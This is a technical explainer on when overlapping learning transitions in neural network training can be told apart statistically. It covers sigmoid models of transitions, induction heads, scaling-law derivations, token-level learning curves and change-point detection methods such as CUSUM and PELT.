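# When overlapping transitions in neural network training can be separated statistically

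## What are a transition, a stage and an identifiable model of training?

A neural network is trained in many small steps. At each step, the network processes a batch of examples, and an algorithm called the optimiser adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its outputs) to reduce a measure of error called the loss. For a language model, the loss on each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token (a word or word fragment) that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A loss of 0.69 nats means the model gave the correct token a probability of about one half.

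A large training run lasts more than a hundred thousand steps, during which a language model learns word frequencies, stock phrases, grammar and how to copy from its context. Some of these changes are slow, some are abrupt, and several may happen at once. Determining afterwards how many changes there were, when each happened and what it altered is a statistical problem. Whether an analyst can solve it depends on how often the model was measured, how noisy the measurements were, and what the analyst is willing to assume about the form of a change.

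Developers save copies of a model's parameters, called checkpoints, at chosen training steps. Researchers load each checkpoint and take measurements such as the average loss, the loss on one particular token, accuracy on a test, or the behaviour of a single internal component. The sequence of measurements across one run is the training trajectory. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released a much-used public suite of 16 language models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and 154 checkpoints for each model. The checkpoints were saved at step 0, at ten doubling steps from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000. One step covers 2,097,152 tokens, so the regular checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart. Other suites have wider gaps between checkpoints. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of changes around step 1,000, did not use SmolLM3, which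 has a checkpoint only every 40,000 steps (about 94.4 billion tokens), or Olmo 3, whose first training stage has none between steps 0 and 1,000.

The standard example of a visible transition comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Transformers contain attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) analysed 34 transformers during training and found that induction heads form abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. In the same window, the benefit of a longer context (the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th) rises from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4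 and stays there, and the average loss shows a small bump. One-layer models show none of these changes, because induction requires two heads in successive layers.

### The sum-of-sigmoids model

The working model treats a transition as one bounded change that follows an S-shaped curve, and treats the training trajectory as a sum of such changes:

$$y(t) = b + \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{t-\tau_k}{w_k}\right) + \varepsilon(t), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

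Here $y(t)$ is the list of measured outputs at time $t$, $b$ is the baseline, meaning their values before any transition, and $K$ is the number of transitions. For transition $k$, the midpoint $\tau_k$ is the time at which the change is half complete, and the width $w_k$ sets how long the change takes. The rise from 10% to 90% lasts about 4.4 widths. The loading $a_k$ is a vector that gives the size and sign of the change in each output. The noise $\varepsilon(t)$ comes from the finite test set and the random order of the training data. The sigmoid, which rises from 0 to 1, is the transition's time profile.

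An invented example has three transitions and three measured losses, with baselines of 4.0 nats for common word pairs, 4.0 for repeated text and 3.0 for simple sums.

| Transition | Midpoint (step) | Width (steps) | Loading: word pairs | Loading: repeated text | Loading: sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 200 | −1.0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| B | 3,000 | 400 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| C | 8,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |

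At step 3,000, transition A is 99% complete, B is at its midpoint and C has barely begun. The loss on repeated text is therefore 4.0 − 0.2 × 0.99 − 0.8 × 0.5, or about 3.4 nats. A and B overlap because B passes 10% at about step 2,120, before A reaches 90% at about step 2,440.

A loading can be positive, which for a loss means that the model got worse. Olsson and colleagues measured the loss on individual tokens in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* and found that some losses fell and others rose during the induction-head change. The loss fell on the end of "Dursleys", a name that recurs in the passage. It rose on "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because the model now assigned a higher probability to "Dursley" after "Mrs".

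The sigmoid has some theoretical support. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) solves the training dynamics of deep linear networks, whose layers lack the nonlinear functions of ordinary networks. When such a network learns one input–output correlation of strength $s$ from a small starting value $u_0$, the learned strength rises along an exact sigmoid. Rearranging the solution gives a width of $T/2s$, where $T$ is the time constant of learning, and a midpoint of $(T/2s)\ln(s/u_0-1)$, so the network learns strong correlations earlier and faster than weak ones. Nonlinear networks trained on the same task behaved similarly, though according to the paper this probably depends on the problem. For a transformer, the sigmoid is an approximation. It is a poor fit for a slow drift without a beginning or end, and a change that later reverses requires two terms with opposite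 loadings.

### Detection, counting, localisation and attribution

Discussions of abrupt learning often conflate four problems. Detection means determining whether anything changed beyond noise and drift. Counting means estimating $K$, localisation means estimating the midpoints and widths, and attribution means estimating the loadings. Data that are sufficient to solve one of these problems can be insufficient for the others.

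The induction-head change is easy to detect because the bump is the only place where the loss curve stops being convex. Most transitions leave no such mark on the curve. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on neural network internals, warns that a featureless loss curve is not evidence that nothing happened. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) argues that many breakthroughs can add up to a smooth curve.

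Even the formation of an induction head can be counted as one transition or three. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and Hill (2024) held chosen sets of activations fixed throughout training on synthetic data, and identified three subcircuits whose interaction produces the single drop in loss. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that three of the 19 pseudo-parameters in a small model make up the induction head. Training only those three gives very similar but slightly faster dynamics. In the sum-of-sigmoids model, the parts count separately only if their midpoints or widths differ, and one loss curve may not show whether they do.

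The spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely a transition can be located. Suppose that a Pythia model formed its induction heads in the same window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Step 1,000 falls at 2.1 billion tokens, step 2,000 at 4.2 billion and step 3,000 at 6.3 billion, so only step 2,000 lies inside the window. The values before and after the window show that a change took place, but the one value inside it can't determine both the midpoint and the width of the change. An early, slow change fits that value as well as a later, quick one. Olsson and colleagues had the same problem with their large models, for which they had only 15 points in time, so they count the coincidence of events in those models as weaker evidence.

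In the narrow sense, attributing a transition means identifying which measured outputs moved together, and a loading records only this. Barez and colleagues use "attribution" more widely, for tracing a transition to components inside the model, such as individual attention heads, which takes further measurements or an intervention. In the induction-head data, for example, the heads and the benefit from context could both result from a third change, such as the model's first use of several layers in combination, and the loadings would look the same as if the heads had caused the benefit.

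### Identifiable and resolvable

A model of training is identifiable if complete, noise-free data determine its midpoints, widths and loadings uniquely, apart from the order in which we label the transitions. A transition is resolvable if it meets a stricter condition, that an analyst can recover it to a stated accuracy from the finite, noisy data available.

The sum of sigmoids is identifiable, provided that no two transitions share both midpoint and width. If time is allowed to take complex values, each sigmoid becomes infinite at evenly spaced points directly above and below its midpoint, the nearest of which are at a distance of $\pi w$. The positions of these points give the midpoint and the width, and the strength of the infinity gives the loading. Where two transitions have the same midpoint, the nearest points belong to the narrower one, so one can identify that transition first,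 subtract it and repeat the process.

Suppose a loss falls by one nat in two equal transitions, each 200 steps wide, with midpoints at steps 3,000 and 3,200. By the argument above, only one description fits this curve if the data are perfect. But a single transition of one nat, with its midpoint at step 3,100 and a width of 210 steps, stays within 0.002 nats of the curve at every step. If the noise at each checkpoint has a standard deviation of 0.01 nats, the two descriptions differ by less than a fifth of the noise. The analyst would need about thirty independent measurements of every checkpoint to reduce the noise to the size of the difference. The size and common midpoint of the change can still be estimated quite well from the same data, but not whether it consists of one transition or two. How far apart two transitions must be to be distinguished depends on the noise, the spacing of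 checkpoints and the loadings.

Uniqueness also depends on the shape assumed for each transition. If a transition may follow any rising curve, a single transition can follow the two-step curve exactly, and then even perfect data from one output cannot determine the number of transitions. A count of transitions is therefore always relative to a stated model.

### Transitions and stages

A stage is a period of training between two boundaries, marked by a characteristic change. Stages divide up training time, so they cannot overlap. A stage may contain several transitions, and transitions can overlap.

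In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) drew such boundaries for a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. At each checkpoint they estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how degenerate the loss landscape is around the current parameters. A lower LLC means there are more ways to vary the parameters without changing the loss. They set a boundary wherever the curve of LLC estimates flattened, at about steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000.

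The five stages do not correspond to five transitions. In the second, the model began to use the positions of tokens, learned common phrases of three and four tokens, and laid the groundwork for its induction circuit. The circuit formed over the next two stages, with heads that attend to the previous token appearing in the third and induction heads in the fourth. The researchers found no significant change in the fifth. They state that the stage boundaries depend on the interval between checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance for calling a slope flat, and whether one takes the slope against time or its logarithm. In three of five training runs with different random seeds, the last stage divided further.

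### Which clock?

A transition's width is a length of time, so calling a change abrupt requires specifying whether time is measured on a linear or logarithmic scale. Suppose one transition has its midpoint $\tau$ at step 1,000 and a width $w$ of 100 steps, and another has its midpoint at step 100,000 and a width of 10,000 steps. The second is a hundred times wider on a linear axis. On a logarithmic axis, a narrow transition has a width of about $w/\tau$, so both have a width of about 0.1. The induction-head window occupies 0.8% of a linear axis for a run of 300 billion tokens, the length of Pythia's. On a logarithmic axis that begins at the first step, it occupies one doubling out of 17, or about 6%.

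A transition's shape also depends on whether time is measured in steps or in log steps. A transition that is a symmetric sigmoid in log time, with its midpoint at step 10,000 and a width of 0.5 in natural-log units, passes 10% at step 3,333 and 90% at step 30,000. In ordinary steps it has a short approach and a long tail, and a fit with symmetric sigmoids may add a second transition to account for the tail. The choice of time scale is therefore part of the model under which the number of transitions is unique.

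The reasons for using log time do not apply to every training process. Hoogland and colleagues use it because the LLC, like the loss, changes less as training goes on. *EdgeBench* (2026), which is about agents learning from environments and not about pretraining, derives it from the assumption that each equal increase in difficulty multiplies the search effort. It allows that processes with fixed cycles, such as daily data refreshes, may need another coordinate. The choice also affects which checkpoints people examine. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) uses 19 of the 154 checkpoints of Pythia's 1.4-billion-parameter model, roughly evenly spaced in log time. The last two are at steps 96,000 and 143,000, so a transition centred on step 120,000 with a width of 3,000 steps would appear only as a difference between those two checkpoints.

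Ordinary progress may also look sudden when plotted against training steps if the optimiser changes the weights more per step at some point. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) tests for this in BERT, a model that learns to fill in blanked-out words, at the point where its attention heads begin to link grammatically related words. The change is abrupt whether plotted against training steps, the size of the weights, their distance from their starting point or the approximate length of the path they have travelled, which is much better evidence of a transition than a steep curve on one axis.

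### Jumps that come from the score

The scoring rule can also produce a jump. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, consider tasks in which an answer counts only if all $L$ of its tokens are right. If each token is independently right with probability $p$, accuracy is $p^L$. As $p$ rises smoothly, accuracy stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. Multiple-choice scoring is more abrupt, since the score on a question jumps from 0 to 1 when the right option becomes the most probable. Over 92% of the claimed sudden abilities they examined in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, appeared under one of these two kinds of score.

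Their subject is model size, but the algebra applies equally to training time, where it also affects localisation. If $p$ follows a sigmoid from 0 to 1 and the answer has five tokens, accuracy reaches one half 1.9 widths after $p$ does, so the two curves give different midpoints for the same transition. Accuracy also rises from 10% to 90% in about a quarter less time than $p$.

Continuous scores remove this artefact, but some jumps remain. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* still finds a clear change in BERT when it replaces accuracy with the amount of attention on the correct word. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measures training progress by pretraining loss and finds that accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score (a squared error on probabilities) all start to improve once the loss falls below the same level. *Random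 Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ in random seed and finds that their results still fall into two clusters under a continuous score.

Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others, and that which jumps in behaviour reflect a change of mechanism is still an open question. Using a continuous score is not enough to answer it. In grokking, a small network fits its training data early and generalises only much later. Its loss on unseen examples is continuous but still drops sharply, even though the circuit that lets it generalise grows gradually throughout the plateau before the drop.

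## Why can a smooth loss curve contain many abrupt changes?

A loss curve shows the average loss over many predictions. If a network learns each prediction abruptly but at a different time, the average can still fall smoothly. Deep linear networks are the simplest case where we can follow this exactly.

### Sigmoids in a deep linear network

A matrix factorisation called the singular value decomposition splits the correlations between a network's inputs and outputs into independent patterns, or modes. Each mode has a strength $s$, its singular value. In the two-layer linear network analysed in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, each mode has in effect one weight in each layer, and its learned strength $u$ is the product of the two. Each weight grows in proportion to the other, so learning starts slowly, speeds up, and stops when $u$ reaches $s$. If the two weights start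 out equal, then

$$T\frac{du}{dt}=2u(s-u), \qquad u(t)=\frac{s}{1+(s/u_0-1)\,e^{-2st/T}}$$

where $u_0$ is the starting value and $T$ the time constant of learning. The formula assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and modes that do not interfere with one another at the start. Simulated networks that start from small random weights follow it closely, with some delay because their modes compete.

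The table gives the learned strength of three modes for $T$ = 1,000 steps and $u_0$ = 0.001. The last column is the sum of the squared errors $(s-u)^2$.

| Step | Mode 1 (s = 4) | Mode 2 (s = 2) | Mode 3 (s = 1) | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 21.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.71 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 10.0 |
| 1,500 | 3.90 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 3.7 |
| 2,000 | 4.00 | 1.20 | 0.05 | 1.5 |
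| 3,000 | 4.00 | 1.98 | 0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4,000 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| 5,000 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 |

The three transitions have midpoints at steps 1,037, 1,900 and 3,453, and widths of 125, 250 and 500 steps. The total error falls without a plateau from the first transition to the last, even though mode 2 reaches 10% of its strength only after mode 1 has passed 90%. Because the error is squared, a mode's contribution to it halves 0.88 widths before the mode is half learned, which makes the transition appear earlier than it is.

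### The quantization model

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) extended this picture to very many transitions to explain neural scaling laws, the empirical finding that a network's loss falls as a power of its size, its training data or its training time. They hypothesize that a model's knowledge consists of discrete skills, called quanta, each of which is either learned or not. They also hypothesize that networks learn the most useful skills first, and that the frequency with which text calls for a skill follows a power law.

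The exponent follows in four steps.

1. Rank the skills by frequency. A random example needs skill $k$ with probability $p_k = k^{-(\alpha+1)}/\zeta(\alpha+1)$, where $\alpha$ is positive and the constant $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ makes the probabilities add up to one.
2. Suppose each example needs only one skill, and that learning the skill lowers the loss on that example from $b$ to $a$. After $n$ skills the average loss is $L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n}p_k$.
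3. For large $n$ an integral approximates the sum, and $\int_n^\infty k^{-(\alpha+1)}dk = n^{-\alpha}/\alpha$. The loss above its floor, $L_n - a$, is therefore proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$.
4. Suppose the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency. Skill $n$ then takes $n^{\alpha+1}$ times as long as the first, so after $t$ steps the network has learned a number of skills proportional to $t^{1/(\alpha+1)}$. Substituting this for $n$ gives $L(t)-a \propto t^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$.

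With $\alpha = 0.4$, the exponent for training time is about 0.29. Doubling the training time adds 64% more skills and removes 18% of the remaining excess loss.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 artificial tasks. In each task, the network must determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits of a 100-bit string is odd or even, and a separate set of control bits identifies the task. Task frequencies follow a power law. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different tasks, while the mean loss fell smoothly. For $\alpha = 0.4$, the researchers measured an exponent of about 0.45, higher than the predicted 0.29, partly because rare tasks took less time to learn than step 4 assumes. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model usually underestimates this exponent.

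### Tokens that depend on one skill or several

Natural text doesn't necessarily divide into tasks this way. Michaud and colleagues, borrowing terms from genetics, call a token monogenic if its prediction depends on a single skill and polygenic if several skills each improve the prediction. They measured the loss on about 10 million tokens in Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting embeddings, the parameters that represent the vocabulary). The loss dropped at one model size on some tokens, but it improved at several sizes on most tokens, which makes most tokens polygenic under their hypothesis.

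This comparison uses one training run per model size, so it does not show when any transition happens within a run. The researchers note that some of the sharp drops could be noise between runs, and that the underlying process may not be discrete at all. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation than a large number of polygenic tokens.

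To look for the skills directly, the researchers clustered tokens by gradient. The gradient of the loss on a token shows how each parameter would have to change to improve that prediction. If the model uses the same internal mechanism for two tokens, their gradients should point in similar directions. The researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats, excluding those it could have copied from earlier in the text. They then computed the angle between every pair of gradients and grouped the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm. Many of the 400 clusters were coherent. In one, the tokens all continued numerical sequences, following the same rule even though the tokens themselves differed.

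If the clusters are skills, their sizes should follow the power law in step 1. The scaling of loss with model size implied a slope of −1.08 on logarithmic axes, and the measured slope was −1.24. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result agrees with the theory but is only a weak test of it. On the artificial tasks, where the true slope was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1. The clusters also come from a single finished model, so they don't show when it acquired each skill.

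Researchers still use the quantization model. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), for example, adapts it to study how a language model's expressive power affects scaling. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that quanta have to be discovered after the fact, often match no interpretable skill, and are usually treated as independent contributions. The independence assumption looks doubtful because, according to *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), earlier work on language-model checkpoints found that models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them.

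### Power laws derived from the training dynamics

The quantization model assumes that skills are learned in steps. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) derived these steps from training dynamics in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*. They solved a simplified model of the same kind of parity tasks, in which each skill's strength is a product of two parameters. As in the deep linear network, each skill follows a sigmoid, with the skill's frequency in place of the singular value. The total loss is a frequency-weighted sum of terms that each depend on one of these sigmoids, and it has the same exponent, $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$, for training time.

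Their calculation also shows why the individual steps are hard to see in the total loss. After a network has learned $k$ skills, learning the next one increases the elapsed training time by a fraction of about $(\alpha+1)/k$ and reduces the excess loss by a fraction of about $\alpha/k$. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the hundredth skill comes about 1.4% later than the one before it and lowers the excess loss by about 0.4%. Dividing the second fraction by the first gives the exponent of the loss curve, $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$.

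Nam and colleagues then compared the formula with a real two-layer network. They fitted one constant to a network trained on a single task, then used it to predict when a network trained on five tasks would begin to learn each one. The predicted start times were close, but the network took longer than predicted to finish learning. Several neurons contributed to each task, each following its own sigmoid at its own speed. The network therefore learned each task through several overlapping transitions.

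In both of these accounts, the skills are separate from the start. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved a similar result for a network that has to find them during training. Their two-layer network learns to imitate a fixed "teacher" network, using a fresh random example at each step. The teacher's $p$-th neuron has weight proportional to $p^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ greater than one half. The learner makes almost no progress on that neuron until shortly before a time proportional to $p^{\beta}$, and then learns it very quickly.

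The remaining squared error is the sum of the squared weights of the neurons not yet learned. After $P$ neurons have been learned, this sum is proportional to $P^{1-2\beta}$. Since $P$ grows as $t^{1/\beta}$, the loss falls as $t^{-(2\beta-1)/\beta}$, or as $1/t$ when $\beta = 1$. This result holds up to logarithmic factors, and only until the learner runs out of neurons. It requires Gaussian inputs, teacher neurons that point in perpendicular directions, and a nonlinear function that produces a long initial plateau. Transformers trained on text meet none of these conditions exactly, so the proof shows that the mechanism is possible, but not whether it occurs in language models.

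### Three transitions or three thousand

All of these derivations start with steps and derive a smooth curve. The steps can't be inferred from the curve, because the same smooth curve could have come from very different sets of transitions.

Suppose a loss curve falls by 3 nats in three broad transitions of 1 nat each, with midpoints at steps 5,000, 8,000 and 12,000 and widths of 500, 800 and 1,200 steps. A second curve falls by the same total in 3,000 narrow transitions of 0.001 nats, each 10 steps wide. Its first midpoint is at the step where the original curve has fallen by 0.0005 nats, its second is where the original has fallen by 0.0015 nats, and so on up to 2.9995 nats.

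If the narrow transitions were instantaneous, the resulting staircase would stay within half a stair, or 0.0005 nats, of the original curve. Giving each transition a width of 10 steps adds less than 0.0001 nats to this difference. If the noise at each checkpoint is 0.01 nats, the staircase and the curve differ by at most about a seventeenth of the noise. An analyst would need to average nearly 300 independent measurements of every checkpoint to reduce the noise to that size. The same construction works for any falling curve, including a power law.

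Most analysts would choose the three broad transitions because that description is shorter. Preferring the shorter description is a sensible way to summarise data, but the description with the fewest parameters need not match how the network learns.

A power-law exponent doesn't settle the matter either. In the derivation by Nam and colleagues, the exponent depends only on the fact that the remaining loss on skill $k$ is some function $f$ of frequency times training time. Leaving out constant factors, the total is

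$$L(t)\propto\int k^{-(\alpha+1)}f\!\left(k^{-(\alpha+1)}t\right)dk .$$

Substituting $x = k^{-(\alpha+1)}t$ turns this into $t^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$ multiplied by a number that depends on $f$, so the shape of $f$ changes the height of the curve but not the exponent. If $f$ drops from 1 to 0 at $x = 0.785$, the network learns each skill instantly. If $f(x)=e^{-x}$, the loss on each skill declines smoothly from the first step. For $\alpha = 1$, the total loss curve is the same in both cases after enough training.

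We should therefore expect a smooth loss curve whether or not it contains abrupt changes, so its smoothness is not evidence for or against them.

### Evidence from individual tokens

To tell the two cases apart, researchers need a finer measurement than the average loss. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate sigmoid to the loss on each of many validation tokens. Their main run trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens. When they aligned the fitted curves at their midpoints, the curves had similar shapes, and the tokens differed mainly in when their loss dropped.

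The rate at which the total loss falls is then approximately

$$-\frac{dL}{dt}\approx\int p(\tau)\,g(t-\tau)\,d\tau$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the distribution of midpoints and $g$ is the average pulse, the rate at which a typical token's loss falls around its midpoint. In smaller models with 19 million parameters, this reconstruction accounted for 95.5% to 98.8% of the variation in the measured rate. Wang and colleagues also compared the same tokens in three training runs with different random seeds. In the examples they present, the drop came at a similar time in every run, which is difficult to attribute to noise.

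The evidence that the drops are abrupt is weaker than the evidence for their timing. The method assigns a sigmoid to every token, including those that improve gradually, and Wang and colleagues describe this as a simple way to extract the dominant event, without claiming that learning follows a sigmoid exactly. An accurate reconstruction of the total is also little evidence of shape, since the previous example shows that many shapes give the same total. Using the learning times to choose training samples doesn't settle the question either. Training more on samples whose tokens were due to be learned in a chosen period reduced the validation loss 11% faster, but in a separate experiment, choosing samples by fitting smooth power laws to the loss on whole samples gave about the same gain, 12%.

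### The case for gradual learning

Some networks do learn gradually at every level. A linear network with a single layer of weights has no product of two growing factors, so each mode starts to improve immediately and slows down as it approaches its final strength. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) contrasts this with the deep network's sigmoidal learning curves, and finds that the time the shallow network takes to learn a mode depends only weakly on the mode's singular value.

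*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends the quantization model and concludes that larger networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel, instead of finishing one before starting the next. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) cites two rival accounts of power-law scaling that don't require power-law frequencies in the data. One study found power-law scaling on synthetic data such as random walks on graphs. Another traced it to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

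Experiments on small models have found both abrupt and gradual learning, sometimes in the same network. In *In-Context Algebra* (2025), the loss dropped sharply when a transformer learned to copy facts from its context. Its abilities to recognise identity elements and eliminate wrong answers appeared together, without a sharp transition. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), as in grokking, models changed gradually inside before their output improved suddenly. They built up internal features that had no visible effect on the loss, and then mastered the whole task at once.

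How much finer measurements help depends on the loadings. In the example with 3,000 transitions, each transition could lower the loss by one nat on a thousandth of the tokens. Averaging over only those tokens would then show an abrupt fall a thousand times larger than the one in the overall loss. But each transition could instead lower the loss on every token by 0.001 nats. No selection of tokens would then reveal the steps, and the analyst would need a different measurement, such as Kangaslahti and colleagues' decomposition of the loss along directions in parameter space.

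## What do change-point methods find when changes are gradual?

Change-point detection is the standard way to search a training trajectory for abrupt changes. The analyst splits the sequence of measurements into segments and describes each by something that stays fixed within it, such as a mean, a slope or a probability distribution. The boundaries between segments are the change points. In the most common version, the mean is constant within each segment and jumps at the boundary, so a gradual transition violates the model even without noise.

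The table gives three invented loss series, in nats, at ten checkpoints. "Sudden" drops by one nat after checkpoint 6. "Slow" is a single sigmoid of one nat, with a midpoint at 5.5 and a width of 1.5 checkpoints. "Double" is the sum of two sigmoids of half a nat each, with midpoints at 4.5 and 6.5 and widths of one checkpoint. Only "Sudden" contains noise, so any mistake a change-point method makes on the other two comes from their shape. The analyst assumes a noise standard deviation σ of 0.1 for all three.

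| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Slow | 3.95 | 3.91 | 3.84 | 3.73 | 3.58 | 3.42 | 3.27 | 3.16 | 3.09 | 3.05 |
| Double | 3.98 | 3.96 | 3.89 | 3.77 | 3.60 | 3.40 | 3.23 | 3.11 | 3.04 | 3.02 |

### CUSUM and PELT

The CUSUM statistic (short for cumulative sum) compares the mean before a candidate position $t$ with the mean after it:

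$$C_t=\frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{t(n-t)}{n}}\;\left|\bar y_{t+1:n}-\bar y_{1:t}\right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of checkpoints. A mean of one or two values is noisier than a mean of five, so the square root scales the difference to have the same noise variance at every position. For "Sudden", $C_1$ to $C_9$ are 4.2, 7.1, 8.3, 9.7, 12.6, 15.5, 12.4, 10.3 and 6.3. The maximum is at $t=6$, the true position of the change. If nothing had changed, each value would be the size of a single draw from a standard normal distribution, so noise alone would be very unlikely to produce 15.5.

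The maximum identifies only one change point. To find more, an analyst can cut the series there and repeat the search on each side, a procedure called binary segmentation. This can fail when several changes partly cancel in the means before and after a candidate cut, so later variants also search many shorter intervals.

Penalised segmentation chooses all the change points together. It minimises the sum of squared deviations from each segment's mean, plus a penalty $\lambda$ for every change point. A common choice is $\lambda = 2\sigma^2\log n$, which is 0.046 here. For "Sudden", the total is 2.46 with no change point, 0.06 + 0.046 = 0.106 with one after checkpoint 6, and 0.05 + 0.092 = 0.142 with the best two, so the method selects one change point.

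Testing every segmentation separately would take too long for a long series. PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), introduced in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (2011), finds the best one by working from left to right. Let $F(t)$ be the lowest cost for the first $t$ checkpoints, with $F(0)=-\lambda$ so that the first segment is free. If the last change point comes after checkpoint $s$, then

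$$F(t)=\min_{s<t}\left[F(s)+\mathrm{SSE}(s+1,\dots,t)+\lambda\right]$$

where SSE is the sum of squared deviations from the segment's mean. For "Sudden", $F(6)=0.04$, with no change point. At $t=7$, starting a new segment after checkpoint 6 costs 0.04 + 0 + 0.046 = 0.086. Every earlier starting point costs at least 0.54 even before the penalty. PELT discards all of those starting points permanently, because no later data could make them the best choice, and at $t=8$ it has only two candidates left to compare. The pruning saves time without changing the answer. For a run with 154 checkpoints the speed hardly matters, but the penalty does, and the analyst has to choose it beforehand.

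### How large must a jump be?

If the changes really are jumps, statisticians know quite precisely when any method can find them. Let $\kappa$ be the size of the smallest jump and $\Delta$ the number of checkpoints in the shortest segment. Wang, Yu and Rinaldo (2018), in *Univariate Mean Change Point Detection*, proved that no method can reliably locate the change points if

$$\kappa^2\Delta<\sigma^2\log n .$$

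Just below this limit, even the best method has a worst-case error of at least an eighth of the series length. Somewhat above it, penalised segmentation locates every change point to within about $(\sigma^2/\kappa^2)\log n$ checkpoints. The $\log n$ factor arises because the method doesn't know where the changes are, and the largest noise value grows with the number of positions it searches.

For Pythia's 154 checkpoints, $\log n$ is 5.0. If the noise is 0.01 nats, the limit is a jump of 0.007 nats when the shortest segment has ten checkpoints and 0.013 nats when it has three. These limits assume the most favourable constant, and constants matter in practice. *An Optimal False Discovery Rate Controlling Procedure for Changepoint Detection* (2026) points out that using a threshold of $\sqrt{3\log n}$ where $\sqrt{2\log n}$ would be enough is equivalent to searching a series of $n^{3/2}$ points,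 which is about 1,900 instead of 154 for Pythia.

The smallest jump and shortest segment describe a series only crudely when its changes differ in size. In *Optimal Change-Point Detection and Localization*, Verzelen, Fromont and colleagues (2020) define a squared energy for each change point, $\kappa_k^2\,\ell r/(\ell+r)$, where $\ell$ and $r$ are the lengths of the segments on either side. With $\sigma=1$, a change point is detectable once its squared energy exceeds a constant times $\log(n/\min(\ell,r))$. If the series contains at most one change, the squared energy only has to exceed $2\log\log n$, and for most positions a constant is enough.

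Two of these results are relevant to neural network training. A large change is not much harder to find when the series also contains many changes too small to detect. Once a change is detectable, the error in its position is about $\sigma^2/\kappa^2$ checkpoints, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\kappa$ is the size of the jump. For a jump half the size of the noise, the error is about four checkpoints. This error doesn't depend on the length of the series, so saving more checkpoints elsewhere in the run doesn't reduce it.

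### Pooling outputs that change together

A jump too small to find in any single output may be easy to find in many outputs together. In *High-dimensional changepoint estimation via sparse projection*, Wang and Samworth (2016) compute the signed CUSUM for every output at every position and arrange the results in a matrix with one row per output. If there is one jump and no noise, each row is the same curve multiplied by that output's change, so the matrix has rank one. Its leading left singular vector, the combination of outputs along which the matrix is largest, is then the loading scaled to length one. They estimate this vector assuming that few outputs change, use it to weight the outputs and combine them into one series, and search that series for a change point. To find several change points, they repeat the procedure on many intervals.

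The paper's illustration has 1,000 outputs, 2,000 time points and three jumps, each affecting 40 outputs. The vector of changes at the first jump has squared length 0.4, and the noise has standard deviation 1. If the 40 outputs share this change equally, each moves by 0.1. With 500 time points on either side, the expected CUSUM is 1.6 for one of these outputs, about the size of the noise, and 10 for the ideal weighted combination. A plain average over all 1,000 outputs, which is what a loss curve provides, would reach only 2.0 even if all 40 outputs moved in the same direction. The procedure located all three jumps almost exactly.

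The basic version assumes that noise is independent across outputs. But losses measured on the same checkpoint share its random fluctuations, and pooling can't average these away unless the pooling weights account for them. Wang and Samworth adapt the weights for this case.

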